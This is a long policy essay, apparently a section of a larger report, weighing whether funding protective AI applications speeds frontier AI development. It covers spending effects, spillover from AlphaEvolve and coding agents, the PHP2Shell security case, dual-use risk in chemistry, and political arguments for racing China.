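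Even if developers buy chips in large blocks, a small programme has the same effect on average as if they bought chips one by one. If a developer orders chips $10 billion at a time, an extra $1 billion will usually make no difference, but about one time in ten it will trigger another $10 billion order.

A beneficial programme adds nothing to research on more powerful AI when a new customer displaces an old one, or when higher prices use up the extra money. That would be just as true of a $10 billion programme, so in these cases the shortage of chips, rather than the programme's small size, keeps it from speeding up the race.

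### Progress borrowed from later

In the discussion under Conjecture's essay, Christiano argued that faster AI progress now tends to mean slower progress later, so some of the lost time might be regained. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the arrival of powerful AI forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on factors such as growing investment, better chips, newly trained researchers and companies building products. A more impressive model can speed these up, but they still take time.

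He also thought that the time just before powerful AI arrives is worth more, because safety researchers can study the systems that matter and the rest of society takes the danger seriously. If AI jumps ahead by a year now and powerful AI arrives half a year sooner, the world loses a year at today's level and gains half a year at more advanced levels. The gain offsets the loss if time at those levels is worth twice as much.

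Christiano guessed that faster AI progress stopped being good for the world around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and that by 2023 it was probably harmful, though less so than people assumed. Conjecture agreed that there was a turning point but put it at GPT-2, a year earlier. It also doubted that the field was bound to end up with large general-purpose language models. If a different approach could have won, delaying an early success might have permanently changed the field's direction, and later progress wouldn't have made up for the delay.

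The preliminary AI Impacts data, in which large advances had no effect on later progress, is some evidence against Christiano's view as well as Conjecture's. If progress now reduced later progress, a slower period should usually follow a large advance. The commenter who described the data still guessed that Christiano was right.

Gan's formula already includes part of the effect Christiano describes, so halving the 1.6 days to 0.8 would count that part twice. A developer that gets ahead reaches each stage before as many new chips have arrived, so it loses some of its lead. If compute didn't grow during the 18 months, the same programme would save 2.6 days, so growth in compute alone reduces the gain by nearly 40 percent.

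Christiano's ratio would hold in 2026 only if progress were limited by something that money can't speed up. The supply of chips is the obvious candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for only a few more years, so if extra revenue helps them get the remaining chips sooner, their growth will also have to slow sooner. Early adoption can work the same way, because it brings in customers who would otherwise have come later.

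The ratio also holds only if early gains don't compound, which is less plausible than it was in 2023 because AI now does some AI research. If chip companies respond to higher revenue by building more factories, chip supply will also become less of a limit. Both effects would let developers keep more of an early lead.

Even if half the lost time does come back, the exchange may be less worthwhile than it was when Christiano wrote. His argument depended on losing time when people could do little to prepare and regaining some of it when they could do more. The world is now three years closer to more powerful AI, and safety researchers already have capable systems to study, so time lost today is more like the valuable time he hoped to gain.

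## Whether people and methods move from applications to frontier models

Those estimates cover only where the money goes. A programme can also produce spillover, where work on a particular application improves general AI capability, and developers can copy a good method at almost no cost.

### A method built for translation

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on machine translation. Most earlier translation systems processed sentences one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so developers can train it on many chips in parallel, using far more text. These advantages also apply to tasks other than translation. All current frontier models use the transformer, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

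A funder applying Forethought's test in 2017 would probably have called translation peripheral, since translating a letter doesn't help anyone build AI. But the method developed for translation did help, which exposes a real weakness in sorting programmes by their purpose. Still, very few projects produce anything comparable, and Anthropic notes that ideas this big arrive years apart. Google also had its own commercial reasons to improve translation, so a charity wouldn't have prevented the discovery by staying out of the field.

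### Tools that speed up AI research

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, grew out of work on scientific problems. In 2023 the company showed that language models could write short pieces of code that helped produce new results on an open problem. AlphaEvolve extends this to whole programs. Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the most promising ones become the starting point for the next round. The method works wherever a computer can score the answer, which includes some old geometry problems and a good deal of Google's own software.

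Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists what the company gained:

- A new rule for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.
- A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made one important routine in Gemini 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.
- Another routine, common in transformers, became up to 32.5 percent faster.
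- A simplified circuit went into the design of a coming Google AI chip.

If Google's AI researchers got their share of the recovered computing power, they would have about 0.7 percent more. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, that saves about 1.2 days, roughly three-quarters of the effect of the $1 billion programme, though only for Google. The cut in training time saves little compute overall, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that part at 12 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 percent for another, MiniMax, compared with about 10 percent for OpenAI. If Google is similar, and only its final runs became faster, it saved 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its research compute.

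By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The tool also reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent and helped the payments company Klarna train one of its largest models twice as fast. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar AI system at Meta wrote routines that ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the ones they replaced, in uses that include Meta's language models and recommendation systems.

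Coding agents probably matter more, because they help with many parts of AI research. In August 2026, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted in May.

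These figures measure activity, and progress may be much slower. OpenAI says its researchers now run more experiments each, but they also have more computing power. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once.

Selective acceleration had little to do with this, because coding agents sell without a subsidy. A hospital that uses an agent to repair its booking system brings the developer some revenue, but this doesn't make the agent better at AI research.

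### What developers learn from customers

The model might get better if its developer trained on the hospital's work. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on requests that customers had typed into its trial interface. Records of people using a model can also be valuable to competitors. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Denain and Wu cite this as a way for a company to catch up without repeating all the research.

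Data from a protective application could help with quite different tasks. In *D-COT* (2026), small language models did better on academic science questions after training on problems in cyber incident response and supply-chain logistics, although the content had almost no overlap. *D-COT* suggests that the models learned to organise their reasoning, for example by collecting the constraints before looking for a solution. A frontier model has presumably learned this already, so the same data would teach it less.

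Developers generally promise business customers not to train on their data without permission. That should keep much of the data from hospitals and waterworks out of training, unless they give permission in exchange for a discount. Developers haven't published figures on how much customers' data has contributed to their current models.

### Where the people go

The AlphaFold researchers are the clearest case of people moving from an application to frontier work. In early 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler joined a Google team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Both then left for Anthropic, as did a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, also reports that nearly a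 quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors of the original AlphaFold papers have left the company.

Many of their former colleagues stayed in science. Some now work on enzymes, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*).

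It's hard to say whether AlphaFold gave frontier research more talent than it took. Jumper trained as a theoretical chemist, so the project may have brought into AI someone who would otherwise have stayed in chemistry. But it also kept him and others working on proteins for years while competitors were building language models. Engineers who spoke to Fortune (2026) attributed departures to poaching by cash-rich rivals, frustration at falling behind in coding, and the chance to get shares in a company before it went public. A programme that does no frontier research can still lose staff to it if frontier work pays better.

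Some moves are hard to classify. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with three other well-known researchers to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering (Fortune, 2026). Their departure took four researchers away from frontier work at Google, but their company may speed up the same work.

### What applications take away

Applications also take engineers, chips and managers' time that could have gone to frontier research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open jobs in March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research roles made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

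Most salespeople wouldn't otherwise be designing models, so hiring them takes little from research. Hiring engineers to help customers install AI takes more, since some of them could have worked on software for training models. Over the year, the share of job openings for helping customers adopt AI rose from 5 to 11 percent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI.

Denain and Wu estimate that one video generator took about 40 percent of the computing that MiniMax used for final training runs in 2025. The generator also belonged to a product line that earned about a third of the company's revenue, so it may have paid for later language models. Managers' attention is harder to measure, but at DeepMind it has recently moved away from projects like AlphaFold and towards general models.

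None of this evidence measures the net flow. Job postings show whom a company wants, but not how many people it hires or where they worked before, and the Financial Times followed the researchers behind one project. Nobody seems to have tried a proper study, which would track many engineers between application and frontier teams for several years and estimate what they would have done without the application.

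### Why science has spilled over less than coding

AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures that scientists had determined in the laboratory. Its data and predictions are of little use for training a better language model. By contrast, a model that repairs a hospital's software can also write software for training AI. Coding is also easy to train models on, because developers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests.

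Skill has often moved from general AI to science instead. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and Mitchener (2025) further trained a general language model from the French company Mistral on 640,730 chemistry problems. The resulting model was better at designing molecules than frontier models and human experts. Chemists gained a useful tool, but its success gave Mistral no obvious way to improve the original model.

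Work from 2025 and 2026 casts some doubt on the separation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training on other subjects improves models at maths, coding and science but helps little with logic, simulation and reading tables. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model improved at maths even when it trained on other subjects, including science. Training on maths raised its score on a hard science test by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 27 from training on science.

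Such gains may not carry over to frontier models, whose developers have no stronger model to learn from. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models that learned from a stronger model's feedback on science or coding questions generally became better at maths. But the improvement seems to have come largely from the stronger model's own skill, which the questions only drew out. Some scientific skills may also be of little use outside science. *SciAgentGym* (2026) found that learning to use the tools of one science helped models in other sciences, while training with generic tools lowered their overall score by 4.9 points.

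Companies are also changing how they do science with AI. DeepMind used to form a team around one problem, such as protein folding. It is now also building systems on Gemini that help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. Money for protein research, which in 2018 might have paid for a separate model, could now pay for making a general model better at planning experiments. AlphaFold's small spillover is therefore weak evidence of how much the science programmes proposed today would spill over.

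### Could better reasoning help safety more?

In a 2026 project, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aims to measure and improve a general skill in language models called conceptual reasoning. The team's update on the funding site Manifund describes this roughly as reasoning about questions where nobody has access to the true answer. Philosophy is the standard example. The team believes improving this skill would help safety research more than capabilities research.

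The reasoning is plausible. A capabilities researcher can often change how a model learns, train it, and see whether its test scores rise. Developers can reward AI for making changes that raise those scores. Safety researchers more often have to judge arguments, such as the argument that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when nobody can correct it. If AI learns to raise scores long before it can judge such arguments, it will speed up capabilities research first.

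The team's main test contains 560 positions on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Epoch AI explains that experts rated the arguments, and a model does well if its ratings follow theirs. Another test, which Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model that assigns a 30 percent probability to a claim shouldn't assign 40 percent to that claim and another both being true.

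The main objection is that capabilities researchers also need to reason well about questions that have no answer key. Anthropic says people still have the advantage over AI in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what coding agents produce. A model that reasoned better about philosophy might well be better at planning AI research too, and so ease one of the current limits on that research.

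The case for funding a small team is that developers have neglected this skill and that progress on it is possible. If so, and if the skill is useful for AI research, developers would benefit from the team's success too. This weakens a reply supporters could make, that a small team is unlikely to advance frontier models when developers are spending billions.

The net effect therefore depends heavily on how much more the skill helps safety research than capabilities research. Suppose powerful AI is 24 months away, and better reasoning makes safety research 20 percent faster and capabilities research 5 percent faster. Powerful AI then arrives after about 22.9 months, by which time safety researchers have done the equivalent of 27.4 months' work, a gain of 3.4 months. Legislators and everyone else whose work hasn't become faster lose 1.1 months. If both kinds of research become 20 percent faster,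 powerful AI arrives after 20 months. Safety researchers then get as much done as they would have without the speedup, while legislators and others whose work hasn't become faster lose four months.

Nobody has measured the two percentages. Before publishing the method, the team could estimate them by giving an improved model both kinds of research task and comparing the gains. Even if the result were favourable, people would still have to trust the model's safety research as well as its ability to do it.

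Measuring conceptual reasoning could also make it easier to train. Redwood Research keeps its collection of arguments private, which makes them harder to train on. But Anthropic describes a way for one model to rate another model's new arguments, and says the ratings are fairly accurate. A developer could use those ratings as a reward in training, which would give conceptual reasoning something close to the automatic score that coding already has.

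### Features that predict spillover

The cases suggest looking for a method that works on other tasks, a use in AI research, and data that could train a general model. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Project | General method | Use in AI research | Reusable training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Little | Little | Little |
| Machine translation in 2017 | Yes | Little | Some |
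| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Coding agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better conceptual reasoning | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Scanning a waterworks' code with an existing model | No | No | Only if the developer keeps the records |

A funder can ask AI researchers whether a tool is useful in their work, and the contract can forbid the developer to train on the data. General methods are harder to deal with, because their inventors may not know how general they are, and once a method is published, anyone can use it. A programme that pays for new methods therefore needs closer scrutiny than one that installs existing tools.

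## Whether tools for defenders also strengthen attackers

Skills developed in a protective programme can spread to attackers as well as to frontier models. The risk is clearest in software security, because defenders and attackers search the same code for the same flaws.

### One skill with two uses

Defenders and attackers both have to read the code, notice where it can go wrong and work out why. The defender then writes a patch, which corrects the flaw, while the attacker writes an exploit, a working method of breaking in through it. But defenders write exploits too, because the people who maintain a popular program get more reports than they can easily handle and want proof that a flaw is dangerous before they rewrite code that millions of websites depend on. So a model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be a worse tool for defence.

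Who gains from the skill therefore depends largely on timing and cost. Defenders who get a strong model first can fix flaws before attackers find them, but the fixes only protect people who install them. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can study what changed to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't updated.

Attackers benefit in particular when attempts are easy to repeat. If an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of working, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can also search their own code repeatedly, and can start before they release it, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that they haven't fixed.

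### The PHP flaws

About 70 percent of websites use the free programming language PHP. In 2024, a developer working for the nonprofit PHP Foundation noticed a fault in how PHP handles memory while fixing another problem found in a security audit. Nobody knew how to exploit the fault, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stalled for months at a time. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

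The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could use the fault to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Calif had built working exploits with some help from AI, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. People had already found the fault, but the audit showed how an attacker could exploit it, and the Foundation made the repair its top priority only after that.

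Calif took 12 days to show that the fault was dangerous, and the PHP developers took another 71 to release patches for it and a related flaw. They gave the patches to large web hosts in advance and asked everyone involved to keep quiet. This worked until 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. A forum user later admitted accidentally breaking the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

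Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October the security company Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released software containing the patch before other PHP users could get it. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release, but Barnes (2026) rejects this defence in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The Foundation brought the public release forward by a day, to the afternoon of 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

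Some attackers had started even earlier. One of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract hackers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. More attempts followed in the hours before the patches came out, apparently from several groups. Amazon, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*, couldn't tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaws or whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

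The mass break-ins that many people expected didn't come. By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen only six successful attacks, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. A few were serious. Attackers reached password data at a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents, according to The Hacker News (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*.

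The security company Dream also described a suspected Chinese campaign that broke into 24 firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out of a network. Its own report, *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), counts 25 servers. On most of them the attackers only left themselves a way back in, but they went further on two that seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found AI tools on the attackers' systems. It made the discovery with its own AI product, so it had a product to promote, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on its report.

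This was partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit and attackers generally had to tailor an exploit to each kind of target. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. It's hard to tell, because the rush to patch and the shutdowns may be why so little happened. The repair was also unfinished. On 19 November PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

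Slow installation of patches seems to have done more harm than the leak. Defenders lost about a day to the leak, but most of the break-ins that Dream described happened two or three days after the patches came out, and Dream thinks the attackers developed their exploit independently. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that VirusTotal identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 showed versions so old that PHP's developers no longer fix them.

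Whittaker considers it possible that the attacker of 17 October stole the details of the flaws, which would mean the audit helped at least one attacker. Whittaker also considers it possible that the attacker found the flaws alone, in which case PHP's users were lucky that Calif had found them two months earlier. Calif and OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day, which suggests that other people with similar tools would soon have found it too.

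### Old weaknesses, cheaper attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Its developers intended it for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with commercial models bought from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

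This case supports critics of defensive AI more directly than the PHP case, because the attackers simply used a defender's tool. The NCSC says the tools are fast, search thoroughly and have a low cost. But it says that they give a typical attacker no new abilities, that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

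So the autumn's attackers didn't need the new flaws that AI audits were finding. Earlier in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

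Organisations that already follow good security practice lose little when such tools spread. The risk is greater for those that don't, such as small waterworks with pumps on the open internet. Attackers used to overlook many of them as uninteresting, but an AI agent can try thousands of such targets for very little money. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable.

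### Giving defenders a head start

Developers have tried to give defenders an advantage by letting them use strong models first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an early version of its model Claude Mythos from the public but gave selected companies and open-source groups access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, most of which were still unpatched. PHP benefited from several such efforts. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, helped the Foundation scan PHP with Mythos. OpenAI supplied the Patch the Planet audit and a tool called Daybreak Red, which checks whether reported flaws are real.

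Between the start of July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. More access to models would give them more reports to read. Money for staff would probably help them more, without helping attackers. Alpha-Omega has also provided some of that money, through a grant that the PHP Foundation (2026) announced alongside a new security team.

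Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model. Defenders get almost no head start from a publicly sold model, because attackers can buy access too, if necessary from an illegal reseller. With a restricted model, the head start lasts until a rival sells something as good or a downloadable equivalent appears. If that takes six months, a repair that takes 71 days, as PHP's did, leaves people almost four months to install it. That is plenty for a large web host, but systems that nobody updates will stay vulnerable.

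The next head start may be more valuable. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says the test contained no deliberately planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC now advises organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to install patches within hours. Small organisations will struggle to patch that quickly, but a town only has to take its pumps off the internet once.

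### Pressure on rival developers

A defensive model can also speed up the capability race even if it helps no attackers. Suppose a developer lets only vetted engineers use a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its rivals will still see governments and hospitals choosing that model, and will want to match it. Training their own models to find flaws would probably also make those models more useful in AI research.

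Vetting users protects against attackers but doesn't reduce the pressure to build more powerful AI. It may even add to that pressure, because organisations that don't get access have a reason to look for another supplier. Releasing the model to everyone would remove that reason, but it would also give attackers access.

There are signs that AI companies are competing for defenders as customers. The PHP Foundation added OpenAI's tools within months of its Mythos scan, and both OpenAI and Mythos's developer are trying to win over operators of critical infrastructure. But it's hard to tell how much this competition improves models' ability to find flaws in code. Developers already train their models heavily on programming because coding agents earn so much, and a model that understands code well will be fairly good at finding flaws in it. Sales to defenders probably add little to that incentive.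 Buyers could add even less by paying for repaired systems instead of for the model with the best hacking score.

### Chemistry and biology

Drug designers face a similar problem, since they need to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues reported that a small drug company had its model seek toxic molecules instead. In under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. But the experiment showed that a model's ability to predict toxicity, meant to make drugs safer, could be used to design poisons with little effort.

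Some developers of biological models now leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants when it trained its genetic model Evo 2. Other developers restrict who can use a model, or block certain requests. Leaving data out is a weaker safeguard for a downloadable model, because users can train it further on the missing material.

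Defenders in biology need a longer lead over attackers than defenders of software do. A patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best to develop, test and distribute. But a biological or chemical attack requires materials and skilled laboratory work, so attackers can't cheaply make thousands of attempts.

### When the leak outweighs the protection

The PHP case suggests a rough test for programmes that look for flaws in shared software. Let f be the share of systems whose owners install the patch promptly, and assume that the rest never do. Without the programme, attackers would eventually have found the flaw themselves and used it secretly for u months before anyone noticed and fixed it. The programme spares the first group those u months. But by publishing a patch it also alerts attackers e months before they would have found the flaw, so the second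 group is in danger for e months longer. If every system counts equally, the programme reduces the total danger when

f × u > (1 − f) × e

If only half of the owners install the patch, as Cisco Talos feared for PHP, finding the flaw is worthwhile only if attackers would have exploited it secretly for longer than they would have taken to discover it. Three months of secret attacks would be enough if attackers would have discovered the flaw within two months, but not if they would have needed a year. If 90 percent of owners install the patch, three months would be enough even if attackers would have needed two years.

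Some systems matter more than others. The large hosts that patch first look after millions of websites, which favours the programme, but the neglected half may include equipment that people's health depends on. The test also assumes that attackers can use a flaw as soon as they hear of it, but most couldn't in the case of PHP.

As attackers get better models, e shrinks because they would soon have found the flaw anyway, which strengthens the case for looking for flaws now. The leak is more likely to outweigh the protection when a programme gives everyone an ability that attackers were still far from having, in software whose users rarely update it. Free tools that automate a whole break-in may already have done more harm than good to organisations that neglect basic security, since they were unlikely to use the tools to test their own systems.

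Paying people to install patches raises f and gives attackers no new information. A subsidy for waterworks is therefore safest when it pays for a technician to install the patches as well as for the scan.

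## Whether visible benefits win political support for faster development

A successful programme can change what legislators are willing to do, even if frontier researchers and attackers learn nothing from it. This could bring powerful AI forward more than the programme's money does. Suppose Congress is considering a law to delay powerful AI by a year. A programme that makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass brings powerful AI forward by 3.65 days on average, more than twice as much as the money from a $1 billion programme would. The water bill's money might save developers 47 minutes, and making the law about 0.009 percentage points less likely to pass would have the same effect. Nobody could detect a change that small, so the evidence has to come from what politicians argue and what voters think.

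### Persuasion and cover

Visible benefits may persuade people to support faster AI development. For example, a patient cured by an AI-designed drug may no longer want to restrain the company that built the model. But people who already want faster development may also use the benefits as a pretext, and critics often fail to distinguish these two claims.

Researchers could test whether visible benefits win support by telling a randomly chosen group about something useful that AI has done, then asking everyone in the study whether they want faster development or weaker rules. Any effect would matter to the race only if it lasted beyond the survey and influenced lawmakers.

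Visible benefits can give politicians cover without changing anyone's mind, because a senator may only need a respectable reason for a vote they already wanted to cast. A gap between the benefit someone cites and the policy they ask for would be evidence of this. One test is to offer the benefit without faster development. A senator who says that state AI laws will keep AI out of hospitals should accept a law that exempts hospital tools but keeps the rules on training frontier models. If the senator still objects, hospitals probably weren't the main reason.

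### What people cite when they ask for speed

When arguing for faster AI development, American politicians seem to appeal to rivalry with China more often than to cures. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Senator Ted Cruz as saying in 2025 that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, without European-style rules. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything, including science and education.

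Companies have made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects what several of them told the White House in March 2025. OpenAI asked for relief from 781 proposed state AI bills, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both cited national security. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage threatened American technological leadership. Abiri, Arbel and Tokson are law professors who set out to study talk of a race, so they would naturally find more of that than talk of medicine.

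AI's supporters also promise a better life. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains. Donald Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

The last column of this table is a judgement about what each promise requires.

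| Speaker | Reason given | What the speaker wanted | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Faster science, higher productivity | No particular policy | Some of it wider use, some of it stronger models |
| Hegseth | Military advantage | AI in many military systems | Mostly wider use |
| OpenAI | National security, competitiveness | Relief from state bills | Depends on the threat |
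| Anthropic | Technological leadership | Rapid deployment, more energy | Wider use for deployment, stronger models to keep the lead |
| Trump | Local prosperity | Acceptance of data centres | Construction, whatever models run there |

The gap is widest for cyber defence. A town can fix its pumps with a model already on sale and a technician to install the patches, so overriding a state's rules on frontier training would not help it. Much of medicine is similar, if Javorsky is right that the successes so far came from small specialised tools. But people who, like Barnett, expect general-purpose agents to cure ageing have a sincere reason to want stronger models soon.

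A gap doesn't prove bad faith either. A liability law might cover both hospital tools and frontier models, and a company could honestly think it would burden both. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 some leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump resisted because of China. That doesn't fit a simple story in which companies talk about cures to hide their real aims and officials believe them.

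### Is there a race to win?

Competition with China justifies faster AI development only if a lead is worth having. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain in which governments give up oversight now because they believe each extra month of speed does more for national security than any rule could. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and racing without safeguards leaves a country safer overall.

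The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly good. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The evidence that rules do little to slow development is weaker. Abiri cites a pilot in which 67 percent of participants said that a voluntary risk framework streamlined their work, and a 15 percent rise in funding for financial start-ups in regulatory "sandboxes", where firms try out products under supervision. Neither is much like a law that stops a training run, and people who want rules to delay powerful AI can't also claim that those rules would slow nobody down.

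Arbel and Tokson add that the race has no finish line and that the leader's advances help its rivals progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Talk of a race may also help create one, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other.

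If that is right, slowing the leader would also slow its followers a little, which weakens the claim that restraint gives China the lead in AI. However, Arbel and Tokson also think Chinese developers can now innovate on their own.

They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. AI that improves itself is a harder case because it could make a small lead grow. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is too weak for now to produce self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin is too small to rely on.

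A short lead can also be worth having if defenders use it to fix their systems. This supports giving defenders early access, but it has little bearing on whether developers should face fewer rules.

### Hoping for cures and wanting rules

When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than any other hope. In the same survey, 71 percent wanted the government involved in AI's development and regulation, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make the decisions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57 percent of Americans expect AI to help medical research, while 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI. These shares total 122 percent, so at least 22 percent must hold both views.

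Hopes for medicine also don't seem to make many people impatient. In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters also choose rules when pollsters tell them that America may lose its lead over China as a result.

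Perhaps people don't expect the benefits soon. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of Anthropic's staff. If doubt is what limits public support for faster development, support might grow once the cures arrive. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Seeing AI cure cancer may also convince voters that it can do their jobs, which could make them expect more unemployment.

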